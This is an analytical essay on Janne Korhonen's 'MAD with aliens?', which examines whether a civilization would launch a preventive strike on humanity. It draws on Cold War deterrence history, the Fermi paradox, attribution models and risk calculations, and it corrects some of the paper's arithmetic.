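# Korhonen's "MAD with aliens?": interstellar deterrence, the Fermi paradox and contact

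## Why aliens might strike first, and what Korhonen set out to test

Interstellar deterrence is the idea that a civilization would hold back from attacking another around a different star because it expected unacceptable harm in return. In *MAD with aliens?*, published in *Acta Astronautica*, Janne M. Korhonen (2013) of Aalto University in Finland applied the idea to a civilization somewhere in the galaxy that detects humanity and concludes that humans may one day become dangerous. Would it destroy them now, without provocation, to remove the risk? Korhonen knew of earlier work on the logic of interstellar conflict and the risks of contact, but of none on this particular case. He argued that such an attack would be a bad gamble for the attacker, and that wars between civilizations should therefore be rare.

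The worry behind Korhonen's question comes from the Fermi paradox, the tension between the apparent likelihood of other civilizations and the lack of any sign of them. The Milky Way has hundreds of billions of stars, many of them much older than the Sun, and even slow starships could cross it in a few million years, a short time by geological standards. Yet nobody has found a signal, a probe or an abandoned mine. The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues where everybody was over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950.

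Many proposed answers to the Fermi paradox involve no violence, such as that life is very rare or that technological civilizations are short-lived. Korhonen picks out two that involve violence or the fear of it. Civilizations may really be hostile, so that contact between two of them ends with the destruction of one or the other. Or they may only believe that contact ends this way, and keep quiet for fear of being noticed. Unlike the first explanation, the second doesn't require any civilization to have the weapons or the will to destroy another, so hiding could be universal in a galaxy where nobody has ever attacked anybody. The hiding explanation is now usually called the dark forest hypothesis, after a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin. Korhonen does not cite Liu, and his examples from fiction are older.

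Korhonen finds mutual destruction the more unsettling of the two, because it would mean that human radio signals may already be inviting an attack. It would also be a strong argument against messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI, or active SETI), the deliberate sending of signals to possible civilizations. Critics of METI object that a message reveals Earth's position to anyone listening. Korhonen wanted to find out how much of that objection still holds after considering the listener's own risks.

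His tools come from the Cold War. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable harm in return. Mutual assured destruction, or MAD, is the special case in which each side can destroy the other even after the other has struck first. The type of attack matters too. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, separates two kinds that politicians often run together. A state attacks preemptively when it believes that its enemy is about to attack, and would rather strike first than second; the standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. It attacks preventively when the danger is more remote and it would rather fight sooner than later, usually because it expects the balance of forces to shift against it. Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak nuclear facility in Iraq was preventive in this sense. An alien strike on a humanity that has not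 yet built a starship would be preventive as well, and this is the only kind of opening attack that Korhonen set out to analyse. (He keeps "preemptive" for a strike on a civilization that has already shown itself to be an aggressor.)

Korhonen's analysis does not cover attacks motivated by ideology, such as xenophobia, or harm caused by carelessness or accident. He assumes that civilizations have some concept of risk and benefit and do not act at random. He grants that aliens might regard eliminating "inferior" species as a sacred duty and do it whatever the danger. He suspects that even irrationally aggressive civilizations can be deterred, but he does not show it. He also does not claim that hostile aliens are likely. He considers peaceful ones at least equally plausible and cites simulations in which cooperative civilizations outlast aggressive ones. He deliberately chooses a hard case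 for deterrence by assuming that the two sides may be unable to communicate peaceful intentions at all. If deterrence works even then, it should work better between civilizations that can talk.

### Resources are a poor motive

Writers on alien contact have proposed many reasons for an attack, including a desire for resources, a wish to be the only power in the galaxy, and indifference to whoever is in the way. Korhonen thinks the resource motive is far-fetched because a crew that spends decades or centuries between stars must recycle nearly everything it uses and command enormous amounts of energy. A civilization able to do that aboard a ship can do it more easily and safely in its home system, so it has little need to raid anyone. Even if it did seek raw materials in other systems, it might prefer asteroid belts and gas giants to an inhabited inner planet.

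Korhonen considers one exception, a civilization that grows exponentially and strips one star system after another. It could fill the galaxy in a very short time by astronomical standards. The results ought to be visible, but astronomers have seen none, so the silence that makes people fear aliens is also evidence against this kind.

Korhonen adds that trade would serve an advanced species better than conquest. The economic principle of comparative advantage holds that two parties gain when each specializes in what it does relatively best, even if one of them is better at everything. This is the weaker part of his case, because the principle shows that trade is better than no trade, but not that it is better than seizure. Shipping anything except information between stars would also be ruinously expensive. His case doesn't depend on trade, though, since a species with cheap, abundant resources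 at home would have no reason to raid.

### The civilization with one star to lose

Fear is a more plausible motive for a first strike than greed, and Korhonen thinks it weighs most on a single-system civilization, which lives around one star and so can be destroyed by one successful attack. He has in mind a society that can explore and industrialize the space around its own sun but cannot, or will not, settle other systems. Such a society has no quarrel with anyone over territory, but it knows almost nothing about its neighbours. Its information about them is years or centuries old, because light takes that long to arrive, and alien minds may be very hard to read even with fresh information. It therefore cannot rule out that they are planning an attack.

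Even with well-meaning aliens, ordinary contact could bring disease, invasive species or damaging information. Korhonen's argument also covers a human colony and its home world as much as it covers two species, because each colony will probably decide on war and peace by itself if travel and communication between stars stay slow.

Any spacecraft that can cross interstellar space in a reasonable time has enough kinetic energy to be a weapon of mass destruction, whether or not its builders meant it as one. Korhonen gives the kinetic energy of each 1,000 kg of spacecraft at five speeds, expressed as fractions of the speed of light, *c*. The right-hand column compares these figures with his estimate of 6.5 gigatons of TNT for the world's entire nuclear stockpile.

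| Speed | Energy per 1,000 kg (gigatons of TNT) | Share of the nuclear stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1*c* | 0.107 | under 2% |
| 0.25*c* | 0.709 | 11% |
| 0.5*c* | 3.33 | 51% |
| 0.75*c* | 11 | 1.7 times |
| 0.99*c* | 130.8 | 20 times |

Relativity gives the kinetic energy of a mass *m* as (γ − 1)*mc*², where γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²), and this formula reproduces every row of the table to within about one percent. Since γ grows without limit as *v* approaches *c*, the energy rises steeply toward the bottom of the table. But even in the top row, one tonne, roughly the mass of a small car, moving at a tenth of light speed carries about twice the energy of the largest bomb ever exploded, which Korhonen puts at 0.05 to 0.06 gigatons.

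Real probes would weigh much more than a tonne. Korhonen's example is a craft like Daedalus, an uncrewed starship that members of the British Interplanetary Society designed in the 1970s. It would reach Earth at 0.12*c* with about 145 gigatons of kinetic energy, some 22 times the nuclear stockpile. That energy implies a mass at impact of a little over 900 tonnes. He estimates that a sensor as good as the Hubble Space Telescope's might in theory detect the probe's heat at 10 to 20 times the distance between the Earth and the Sun, when it was some 12 to 24 hours from impact. But the infrared light would take one to three hours to reach Earth from there, so the usable warning is nearer 10 to 20 hours. It would be shorter if the attacker had tried to hide the probe.

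Energy is only a rough guide to destruction. A nuclear arsenal spreads its yield over thousands of targets, while a probe delivers all its energy to one spot, so a 145-gigaton impact would not necessarily do 22 times the harm of a nuclear war. It would still be devastating, and the probe is a primitive craft that humanity itself might be able to build fairly soon.

To a frightened observer, a starfaring neighbour is therefore dangerous whatever it intends, since accident or lunacy could do the same harm as malice. Paolo Musso, writing about active SETI a year before Korhonen, thought that only a "very evil species" would destroy another civilization. Korhonen disagrees, arguing that a cold and somewhat paranoid calculation would be enough. A single-system civilization can attack across interstellar space only if it has the same kind of machine it fears in others, so its neighbours could reason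 about it in the same way.

### The war that Washington did not start

American officers reasoned like this about the Soviet Union as soon as the Second World War ended. RAND traces the argument from 1945, when the United States had the only atomic bombs and knew its monopoly would not last. General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, told a newspaper early in 1946 that the one defence against the atomic bomb was to "hit it before it starts". General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, saw two acceptable outcomes, an enforceable world ban on atomic weapons or exclusive American supremacy. By 1948 the Air War College had concluded that military action before the Soviets got the bomb appeared to be the only ultimate means of security.

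Korhonen uses a later, blunter example. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to "deliberately precipitat[e] war with the USSR in the near future", before the Soviet Union had enough thermonuclear weapons to seriously threaten the continental United States. Another study of the period dismissed anyone who preferred to wait and rely on retaliation as a "pseudo-moralist".

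According to this reasoning, a war that has some chance of breaking out each year will eventually break out, and it will be worse the later it comes because arsenals are growing. The sensible course would then be to have the war now, as the less bad of two terrible outcomes.

Korhonen calls this logic mathematically sound, but it holds only if the annual risk of war does not fall too quickly. If that risk is a constant *p*, the chance of avoiding war for *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which shrinks towards zero. At one percent a year, the chance of war within a century is about 63 percent. But if the risk starts at one percent and halves every year, the chance that war ever comes is only about two percent. Advocates of preventive war tacitly assumed that nothing would make the rivalry safer. Any argument that two civilizations must eventually collide because they have so much time rests on the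 same assumption.

In Washington the "pseudo-moralists" won, which Korhonen explains mainly by the threat of retaliation. American forces of the late 1940s could not be sure of winning a preventive war, and after the first Soviet bomb in 1949 some warheads would almost certainly have reached American cities. Eisenhower made much the same point in public. When a reporter asked in August 1954 about calls for preventive war from people in high places, Eisenhower (1954, *The President's News Conference*) answered that such a war was "an impossibility today". A preventive war was supposed to avert a later catastrophe through quick action, but a war that left several cities in ruins would itself be catastrophic. When another reporter asked whether his objections were purely military, he said there were moral and political ones too, but that the idea was too unthinkable to need them.

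That December the planning board of the National Security Council (1954) wrote the rejection of preventive war into a draft of basic policy. The planners expected the Soviet Union to be able to deal the United States a crippling blow within about five years, and they saw no way to stop the growth of its arsenal except by agreement or large-scale military action. They still ruled out starting such action, as unacceptable to the United States and its major allies. They also foresaw that the approaching balance could produce "mutual deterrence", with each side strongly inhibited from starting a general war. The yearly risk of war might then fall as the arsenals grew, though they thought miscalculation or a technological breakthrough could still bring one about. The National Security Council repeated the ban on preventive war in a later report and extended it to China.

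Korhonen calls fear of retaliation a major reason for this restraint but "far from the only" one. Between 1945 and 1949, for example, the Soviet Union had no bomb to retaliate with, yet the United States did not attack, although many people urged it to. The former secretary of war Henry Stimson called the idea "worse than nonsense" because of what the world would tolerate and what Americans took themselves to be. John Foster Dulles, later Eisenhower's secretary of state, thought an attack would endanger the country's free institutions. As RAND reports them, neither man's objection was based on fear of Soviet revenge.

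Yet retaliation need not be nuclear. Burr (2007), introducing declassified records of an Air Force commanders' conference in April 1950, quotes the chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, wondering what good it would do to knock out Russian industry if the Soviets overran Europe. The commanders also worried that they did not know where the key Soviet nuclear sites were. So there were military reasons for doubt too, beyond the fear of a Soviet bomb.

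Korhonen likens a paranoid civilization listening for human signals to the United States during its nuclear monopoly, when it could strike hard but knew that the Soviet Union was getting closer every year to being able to strike back. The United States did not attack, which supports his argument, but it is less clear that it held back for reasons that would also apply to aliens. Allies, voters and moral scruples all restrained Washington, and an alien government may have none of them.

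### From the Cold War to the stars

Korhonen acknowledges that the analogy can fail. Inhibitions against killing may be weaker when the target is another species, as the human treatment of dolphins and chimpanzees suggests. Fallout and nuclear winter would have hurt an attacker on Earth, but they would not reach one light years away. The attacker may also be vastly more advanced, since the median terrestrial planet in the galaxy is probably 1.8 billion years older than Earth.

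Some of the differences, however, make deterrence stronger. Critics of MAD have long doubted that a state would carry out such terrible and disproportionate retaliation. But retaliation is hard to call disproportionate against an enemy that has just tried to exterminate the whole species, and the weaker scruples that make a first strike easier also make revenge easier. MAD on Earth also requires large forces on constant alert, which creates a risk of accidents. That readiness is unnecessary when weapons take decades or centuries to arrive.

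The remaining objection is that attackers may always be so far ahead in technology that the victim can do nothing to them, which would make deterrence irrelevant. Korhonen replies with a small table of outcomes, in which "cooperate" means trade and other dealings that benefit both sides.

| | Victim can never be a threat | Victim can be a threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker strikes** | No gain in security | Victim may retaliate |
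| **Attacker holds back** | No gain in security; victim may cooperate | Victim may attack or cooperate |

If the victim can never be a threat, holding back is better, because a strike uses resources without improving the attacker's security, while restraint keeps cooperation possible. Korhonen adds that a civilization a billion years old would have had time to explore the galaxy and post automated sentinels in most star systems, so a hostile one would have been foolish to wait until its victims had developed technology. If the victim can be a threat, the attacker has a reason to strike, but the victim may be able to hit back. The attacker's dilemma is therefore that it has a reason to strike only when doing so is dangerous, since an attacker too advanced to fear retaliation doesn't need to attack.

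This neat argument answers the usual picture of godlike invaders, as long as fear is the only motive. But the right-hand column has two difficulties. The first is that it does not favour either choice, because holding back is also dangerous when the victim may attack. If the harm would be equally great either way, and we ignore the resources an attack would use and the lost chance of cooperation, striking is the better choice whenever punishment is less likely than an attack by the victim if left alone. The table shows that punishment is possible, but not that it is the more likely of the two, and the generals who wanted war with the Soviet Union would have said that a Soviet attack was nearly certain.

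The other difficulty is timing. "Can be a threat" may mean now or in five hundred years, and a preventive attack is meant to strike while the victim is still weak but could become dangerous. Such a victim belongs in the right-hand column because of what its descendants might do, yet it may have nothing to retaliate with when the attack comes. Korhonen's dilemma therefore applies only if a victim that was helpless when the attacker first saw it has become dangerous by the time the weapons arrive, or if survivors or neighbours can retaliate afterwards.

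## Why a first strike could fail to prevent retaliation

Korhonen argues that distance gives a helpless victim time to become dangerous. The attacker sees the victim as it was long ago, and its weapons then take a long time to arrive. The intelligence lag is the total time between the events the attacker observes and the arrival of its attack.

Korhonen assumes that no attack is certain to succeed. Self-contained habitats far out in the victim's system might survive, or colony ships might have left before the weapons came. He also assumes that technology has practical limits, so civilizations can eventually do little more to protect their habitats, and that no defence is certain to stop every attack. Finally, he assumes that peaceful intentions are hard to verify without a physical visit and that nothing travels faster than light, though he thinks his conclusions would largely hold even if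 something did.

These assumptions favour the side that retaliates. To avoid retaliation, an attacker must destroy nearly all of the victim's ability to strike back, which requires recent and precise knowledge of every target. The victim only has to keep enough of that ability to threaten unacceptable damage, and it can rely on old information because a planet's orbit is predictable for centuries. Korhonen sees the same imbalance in nuclear forces, where the capability for a perfect first strike is far harder to build than a deterrent.

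No attack is certain to succeed, but this alone would not deter anyone, because an attacker that was 99.9 percent sure of success might well accept the remaining risk. The argument therefore depends on how much doubt the practical obstacles create.

### The intelligence lag

If the victim is *d* light years away, its light takes *d* years to reach the attacker, and a weapon moving at speed *v* takes *d* × *c*/*v* years to reach the victim. The lag between the light leaving the victim and the weapon arriving is the sum of the two, plus any time the attacker spends deciding and building. For a weapon that moves at nearly the speed of light, the two travel times add up to about 2*d* years.

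Korhonen estimates the distance between neighbouring civilizations by treating the galaxy as a disk with a radius of 50,000 light years and a thickness of 1,000. Its volume is about 7.85 trillion cubic light years. If a million civilizations are spread evenly through it, each occupies a cube about 200 light years on a side, so neighbours are about that far apart and the lag is at least 400 years. With 100,000 civilizations, the spacing is about 430 light years and the lag almost 900 years.

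These figures apply to civilizations on a regular grid. If civilizations arose independently, their positions would be closer to random, with clusters and gaps. The nearest neighbour is the most able to attack in time, and *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) uses the standard formula for its distance in this case. With *n* civilizations per unit of volume, the chance that the nearest lies within a distance *r* is 1 − exp(−4π*nr*³/3). The average distance to the nearest neighbour is then about 0.55 of the grid spacing, which nearly halves the lag.

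| Civilizations in the galaxy | Grid spacing (light years) | Minimum lag (years) | Average distance to nearest, if random (light years) | Minimum lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 400 | 110 | 220 |
| 100,000 | 430 | 860 | 240 | 475 |

Humanity might gain a permanent foothold in space before a first strike could arrive. Korhonen, writing in 2013, thought this would probably take only 100 to 200 years. Suppose an alien civilization first noticed a radio signal that left Earth in 1940. From 200 light years away, a weapon at nearly light speed could arrive around 2340, long after the period Korhonen estimated. From 110 light years away, it could arrive around 2160, in the middle of that period. In a galaxy with a million civilizations, about one in ten would have a neighbour within 60 light years, so a weapon could reach them within about 120 years of their signal's departure.

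The lag would also be longer if the weapon were slower or civilizations were rarer. A weapon as slow as the Daedalus probe, at 0.12*c*, would take more than 900 years to cross 110 light years, making the total lag over a thousand years. Civilizations may be much rarer than Korhonen assumes; he calls his figure of a million highly optimistic. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* combines published estimates of how common civilizations are and finds about an even chance that the nearest detectable one is within a kiloparsec, or 3,260 light years. At that distance the lag would be at least 6,500 years. *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox* (Prantzos, 2020) gives typical distances of several hundred light years even for 100,000 civilizations.

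The correction for random positions weakens Korhonen's argument only in a crowded galaxy, where the lag may be too short for a young civilization to prepare. In that case, he relies more on witnesses.

In Korhonen's worst case for the attacker, its fleet arrives to find that centuries of progress have given the victim better technology. This fits poorly with his assumption that technology has limits. An attacker already near those limits would have little to fear from being overtaken, although the victim might still have caught up enough to hurt it.

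The fleet could also update its information on the way. As it approached the victim, it would receive ever more recent light, and at high speed it would see the victim's history sped up. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers an extreme case, a vessel travelling towards Earth so close to light speed that its Lorentz factor γ is about 10,000. It would see the roughly 10,000 years from hunter-gatherers to the Voyager probes pass in less than a year. A fleet that saw its victim grow dangerous could perhaps call off the attack, as Korhonen allows, but it would have little time to improve its weapons.

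The same paper treats this rapid emergence of threats as a motive for hiding or for striking first. The lag also makes delay dangerous, since a neighbour that looks primitive may already have starships. A frightened civilization might decide to attack at the earliest sign of life, perhaps after finding a planet with a suitable atmosphere. Korhonen answers that aliens who did this should have destroyed humanity long ago. Humanity's survival is some evidence against such aliens, but it is weaker than it looks, because only the inhabitants of a planet that has not been destroyed can ask the question.

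### Judging a stranger's strength

Even with fresh information, an attacker might misjudge what it saw. Two species are very unlikely to develop technology at the same moment in a galaxy billions of years old, so people often argue that any aliens humanity meets will be far more advanced. Korhonen points out that the aliens would be just as unsure which side was ahead, because a civilization that detects its first neighbour knows only that the two are probably not evenly matched.

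An attacker may be unable to tell from signals how advanced a civilization is, because advanced technology need not leave visible traces and old technology often survives as a hobby. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century invader who approaches a modern seaside resort, sees the sails of the pleasure boats and concludes that his war galleon is safe. Weak radio signals from Earth might mislead an alien in the same way, or even be a deliberate decoy.

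The example works best for an attacker that has only just arrived. One that had watched the coast for centuries would have seen steamships replace nearly all the sailing ships. Likewise, an old civilization that had monitored Earth for a long time could have seen a silent planet begin to transmit, which would suggest a young society much more than an ancient one that still uses old technology. The observers still could not tell how fast that society would develop, and Korhonen doubts that all cultures progress at the same pace.

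Korhonen thinks even a very old civilization is unlikely to have learned to make these judgements from experience, because it would have had to fight many aliens and survive, and the cost and uncertainty of interstellar war should make such wars rare. This argument is partly circular, because he uses the rarity of wars to show that attackers cannot judge their victims, and that inability to explain why wars are rare. A civilization might also learn by watching others fight or through peaceful contact. But experience with one species might be a poor guide to the next, and each new war would still be risky.

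### Survivors

Survivors of an attack would have proof that someone is willing to exterminate them. The worse the attack, the more reason they would have to think they must retaliate to survive. The two sides would find it nearly impossible to agree on a peace and verify it, so Korhonen concludes that only complete extermination would make the attacker safe.

To show how quickly a remnant could recover, Korhonen supposes in the accepted manuscript that 5,000 people survive on Earth and grow in number by one percent a year, and says they would reach seven billion in little more than 700 years. The arithmetic is wrong. A 1.4-million-fold increase at that rate would take ln(1,400,000)/ln(1.01), or about 1,420 years. After 700 years there would be only about 5.3 million people. At two percent a year, reaching seven billion would take about 715 years, so Korhonen may have used that rate by mistake.

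Korhonen also calls one percent annual population growth "mediocre by historical standards", but that rate is optimistic for the survivors. World population growth passed one percent a year only in the twentieth century and peaked at a little over two percent in the 1960s. At 0.1 percent, still fast for a pre-industrial society, the recovery would take some 14,000 years.

Even with the correction, the plan fails if the attacker wants permanent safety. Korhonen regards a gain of 700 years as a massive failure, and 1,420 years is hardly better on a galactic timescale. He says much the same about knocking the victim back to the Stone Age, which might gain the attacker some tens of thousands of years.

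But the correction does matter for an attacker that can strike again. Suppose it lives 200 light years away and sends a second wave as soon as it sees that the first left survivors. The news takes 200 years to reach it, and the weapons take another 200 to arrive. In those 400 years, 5,000 survivors would become about 14 million at two percent growth, but only about 270,000 at one percent. The smaller population would be easier to destroy and much less likely to have rebuilt an industry able to reach the stars.

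The attacker could also leave automated sentinels behind to hunt survivors and warn of retaliation. Korhonen objects that this would make the attack more expensive, complex and uncertain. The projectile would hit the planet at nearly light speed, so the sentinels would need separate craft that could slow down at the target. A civilization that believes its existence is at stake might still accept that burden.

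The number of survivors is also a poor measure of their ability to retaliate. A few thousand people in a well-equipped habitat in the outer solar system might be more dangerous than millions of farmers on a ruined Earth. Survivors might choose to stay hidden, since attempting revenge would reveal that they were alive. Korhonen grants that they might never want to strike back, or never manage it, but the attacker could not be sure of either.

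### Witnesses

Even complete extermination would not rule out retaliation if a third party found out. A civilization that destroys a harmless neighbour is a danger to others, and Korhonen argues that they might attack it preemptively. He thinks the third party would be taking a different kind of gamble from the original attacker, because it would be acting against a proven aggressor whose methods it had seen. The original attacker would have longer to prepare for this than for retaliation by the victim, because the warning to the third party also travels no faster than light. But it might not know how strong the third party was, or even that it existed. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) lists Korhonen among the writers who make this point about undetected witnesses without a formal model.

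Korhonen argues that any civilization near enough to witness a first strike would more likely be an offshoot of the victim's or the attacker's species than an unrelated one, because intelligent species are probably rare. A colony of the victim would probably be in regular contact with its home world and could raise the alarm even if the attack succeeded. Offshoots of the attacker's species would also have reason to worry, because they need the same kinds of habitat as the attacker, and a government willing to exterminate aliens might use force against its own species. They might also suffer from any retaliation, which is unlikely to be very selective.

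Contact with the victim matters because an impact would be hard to see from another star. In less than two millionths of a second, the Sun gives off as much energy as the 145-gigaton impact of a Daedalus-type probe. An unrelated civilization many light years away might notice the launch or the sudden end of the victim's transmissions, but a sister colony would know much sooner that something was wrong.

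In a crowded galaxy, civilizations might be close enough together for an attack to arrive before the victim can prepare. Korhonen's answer here also relies on witnesses, since many other civilizations would then be close enough to notice the attack. Estimates of the number of neighbors support this argument. If the galaxy had a million civilizations, one near the middle plane of the disk would have about 67 others within 500 light years, compared with about seven if there were only 100,000.

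It is unclear whether other civilizations would act against an aggressor. Each would benefit if the aggressor were destroyed, but the one that attacked it would risk retaliation. Each might therefore wait for another to act, or conclude that it should keep quiet. Korhonen expects peaceful civilizations to have an interest in joining forces against an aggressor, though he admits that they would be too far apart to save one another from a surprise attack. His argument is strongest for the victim's colonies, which would want revenge and need to protect themselves.

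### Attacks without a known culprit

Survivors and witnesses can punish an attacker only if they know who it is. The essayist Gwern Branwen makes this his main objection to interstellar deterrence in *Colder Wars*, where he argues that MAD will not work in space and that first strikes are almost guaranteed. He accepts that a victim could prepare to retaliate after its own destruction. For example, a fleet could wait in deep space, listen to a regular broadcast from home, and set out for revenge if the broadcast stopped. But it would not know where to go unless it could identify the attacker.

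Branwen argues that a nuclear attacker on Earth cannot hide. Satellites can trace a missile to its launch site, and the mix of isotopes in the fallout can identify the country that made a smuggled bomb. In space, an attacker could slip into the Kuiper Belt, the region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, and send one of them towards Earth. Investigators would learn only that the object came from their own solar system. An attacker could also take a body from a third party's system and throw it at the victim, who would then retaliate against the wrong civilization.

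Such a weapon could certainly be large enough. Branwen gives the mass of Halley's Comet as 200 to 300 trillion kilograms. At 50 kilometres per second, a plausible speed for an object falling from so far out, it would hit Earth with around ten thousand times the energy of the world's nuclear stockpile. But without a powerful engine it would take roughly half a century to fall from the middle of the belt, which gives the victim a chance to see it and push it aside. A fast interstellar probe gives only hours of warning, but the Sun's gravity barely bends its path, so its direction of arrival points back towards its origin unless it changed course. The attacker must therefore choose, to some extent, between surprise and anonymity.

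Branwen himself is unsure that attackers have the advantage. In a section titled "Nowhere to Hide", he accepts that a network of telescopes linked to a massive laser would beat any half-plausible fleet of spaceships. Defenders can dig deep into a planet and use its oceans to absorb waste heat, while a ship has little armour and is hard to cool. A guided asteroid is a harder target because it could carry its own lasers and would only have to last until impact. He calls the balance unclear but then assumes the defender fares badly, and his near-certainty about first strikes depends on that assumption.

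Korhonen partly answers this by arguing that the attacker can never be sure its victim won't trace the attack. The victim might capture agents in the Kuiper Belt or find equipment they left behind, and Branwen allows for both possibilities. Still, a chance of being traced deters less than a near-certainty. If the victim has only an even chance of identifying the attacker, the attacker's expected punishment is half what it would be if identification were certain.

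Uncertain blame has further effects, which *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) examines with a model inspired by cyberwarfare. Several potential attackers face one defender, who sees an ambiguous signal and wants to punish only the guilty. The defender can miss an attack, see one that never happened, or blame the wrong party. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, it draws suspicion away from the others, who then attack more often too. The most aggressive parties are also the most tempting to imitate. In a galaxy, a civilization with a notorious neighbour could attack and let suspicion fall on that neighbour.

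Better detection can even weaken deterrence. In one of their examples, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks. But when the evidence points to Israel, Iran is 76 percent sure and retaliates, so Israel passes up one in five opportunities to attack. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected attacks look like Saudi ones. Iran is now never more than two-thirds sure who attacked, so it stops retaliating, and both countries attack whenever they can. The survivors of an interstellar attack might likewise be too unsure who attacked them to retaliate.

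Two features of the model may not apply between stars. The defender knows the full list of suspects, while a victim in space may not even have detected its attacker. How sure the defender needs to be also depends on how much it wants to avoid punishing an innocent party. Survivors who expected another attack might be willing to punish innocent parties and strike every neighbour they knew of, so hiding would not protect an attacker that was already on their list. Baliga and colleagues also find that the defender deters better by committing in advance to some retaliation it would not choose afterwards, though it may do best to hold back when the evidence is especially ambiguous. Branwen's waiting fleet could carry out such a commitment if someone had given it a list of targets before the broadcast stopped.

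## How likely punishment is, and how much risk deters

Korhonen combines the obstacles facing an attacker in a single formula. An attacker escapes punishment only if four things all go right, so its risk is one minus the chance that they do:

P(punished) = 1 − P(identified) × P(hit) × P(destroyed) × P(no third party acts)

- P(identified) is the chance that the attacker's intelligence is good and recent enough to pick out the essential targets of the victim and its allies.
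- P(hit) is the chance that the weapons strike those targets with enough force.
- P(destroyed) is the chance that the attack permanently ends their ability to retaliate.
- P(no third party acts) is the chance that no other civilization is both able and willing to attack the aggressor.

The intelligence lag, survivors and witnesses all lower one or more of these chances. Korhonen supposes some values for the chances rather than estimating them, and leaves readers to judge whether a real attacker could reach those values. If the attacker is 95 percent sure of each factor, the chance that all four go right is 0.95⁴, or about 0.815, which leaves a 0.185 risk of punishment. At 90 percent, the risk is 0.34. To get the risk below one percent, the attacker would need to be about 99.75 percent sure of every factor.

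Multiplying the factors is exactly right if each one is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps have succeeded. P(hit), for example, must be the chance of hitting the targets once the attacker has identified them correctly. Korhonen calls the product a joint probability but does not say whether the individual figures are conditional in this way. If they are separate estimates, they only narrow the risk to a range. The risk is lowest if all the failures happen together, when it is no greater than that of a single failure, and highest if no two failures ever coincide, when their chances add up.

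| Confidence in each factor | Risk from Korhonen's formula | Possible range if the estimates are separate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34% | 10–40% |
| 95% | 18.5% | 5–20% |
| 99% | 3.9% | 1–4% |
| 99.75% | 1% | 0.25–1% |

Korhonen's figures are near the top of these ranges, and some of the failures seem likely to overlap. An attacker that overlooked a habitat in the outer system would also fail to hit or destroy it, and its inhabitants might then alert a third party. If the 95 percent figures are separate estimates, the true risk could therefore be well below 18.5 percent.

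### From ten cities to a whole civilization

Korhonen again uses nuclear strategy to estimate how much risk would deter an attacker. Bruce Blair and four colleagues, writing in 2010 about cuts to the American and Russian arsenals, considered the ability to destroy any ten cities in retaliation an adequate deterrent. The ten largest cities in the United States had 24.5 million inhabitants, about 7.9 percent of the population. Korhonen rounds this up to 10 percent and infers that the threat of losing a tenth of everything is enough to deter. Other writers thought that about a million deaths and the loss of a sizable part of the infrastructure would be enough, so he sets the threshold somewhere between 1 and 10 percent of total loss. An 18.5 percent risk of losing everything is an expected loss of 18.5 percent, which is above that range.

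This comparison treats a one-in-ten chance of losing everything as equal to the certain loss of a tenth. That probably understates how strongly the risk would deter a single-system civilization, because a country can rebuild after losing a tenth of its people, but extinction is permanent.

Other assumptions overstate the risk. The formula gives the chance that an attack goes wrong, which is only an opportunity for punishment. To turn this into an expected loss of 0.185, Korhonen has to assume that someone answers every flawed attack, strikes the right party, and destroys it completely. If retaliation always came but destroyed less than about 54 percent of the attacker, the expected loss would be below 0.1. It would be about 0.093 if retaliation were total but the victim had only an even chance of finding the culprit, and about 0.046 if retaliation also destroyed only half the attacker.

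All three results are above 0.01, so whether they would deter an attacker depends on which end of Korhonen's range is right. Total destruction of the attacker is hard to reconcile with his assumption that no attack is certain to exterminate its target, since the attacker could have remote habitats too. He writes that a single probe might endanger the "planet-bound part" of the attacking civilization, and the size of that part would vary between civilizations.

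The ten-city standard also comes from a time when neither Washington nor Moscow expected to be wiped out if it failed to strike. A government that did expect this might accept the loss of ten cities. How much risk deters depends on what the attacker thinks will happen if it does nothing, and Korhonen's formula leaves this out.

### The danger of waiting

If, as before, the harm is equally great either way and nothing else matters, an attacker that is 95 percent confident in each factor is better off striking whenever the chance that the neighbour would otherwise destroy it is above 18.5 percent. At 90 percent confidence, the chance must be above 34 percent.

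A constant risk of only one in 5,000 a year would reach the lower of these levels in a little over a thousand years.

A strike can remove only the danger that remains when it lands. If the neighbour is 200 light years away, it has at least 200 years to launch its own attack before the weapons arrive, and destroying it would not stop anything already on the way. The attacker should therefore compare the risk of punishment with only the danger its strike would prevent, which may be much less than the whole.

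Korhonen's argument that waiting is safer depends on neighbours being unlikely to attack. His best reason for thinking so is that they also fear retaliation, but a neighbour that expects to be attacked whatever it does has less to lose by striking first.

### The Hobbesian trap

In a Hobbesian trap, two parties who both prefer peace attack because each fears the other will. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, argue that contact between civilizations could lead to one. They start from a view in the philosophy of language that words get their meaning from their use in a context. People can learn an unknown language by interacting with its speakers and seeing what they do, but signals exchanged between stars provide no such context. Korhonen assumes that a promise of peace would be hard to verify, while Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis argue that the other side could not even understand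 it.

Their analysis is informal. According to Dam, they start with a two-player game of the Cold War in which war is the risk-dominant outcome, and then extend the reasoning, in words, to first contact. They write that the conclusion that humanity should strike first "might be premature".

An outcome is stable if neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. When a game between two evenly matched sides has two stable outcomes, the risk-dominant one is the one reached when each side makes its best choice, assuming the other is equally likely to choose either option. The table below illustrates this, with the loss of everything set at 100. Striking a peaceful neighbour brings a loss of 20, close to Korhonen's 18.5 percent risk of total loss. If both sides are determined to strike, either may strike first, and the average loss is 60.

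| Own choice | Neighbour holds back | Neighbour strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −100 |
| **Strike** | −20 | −60 |

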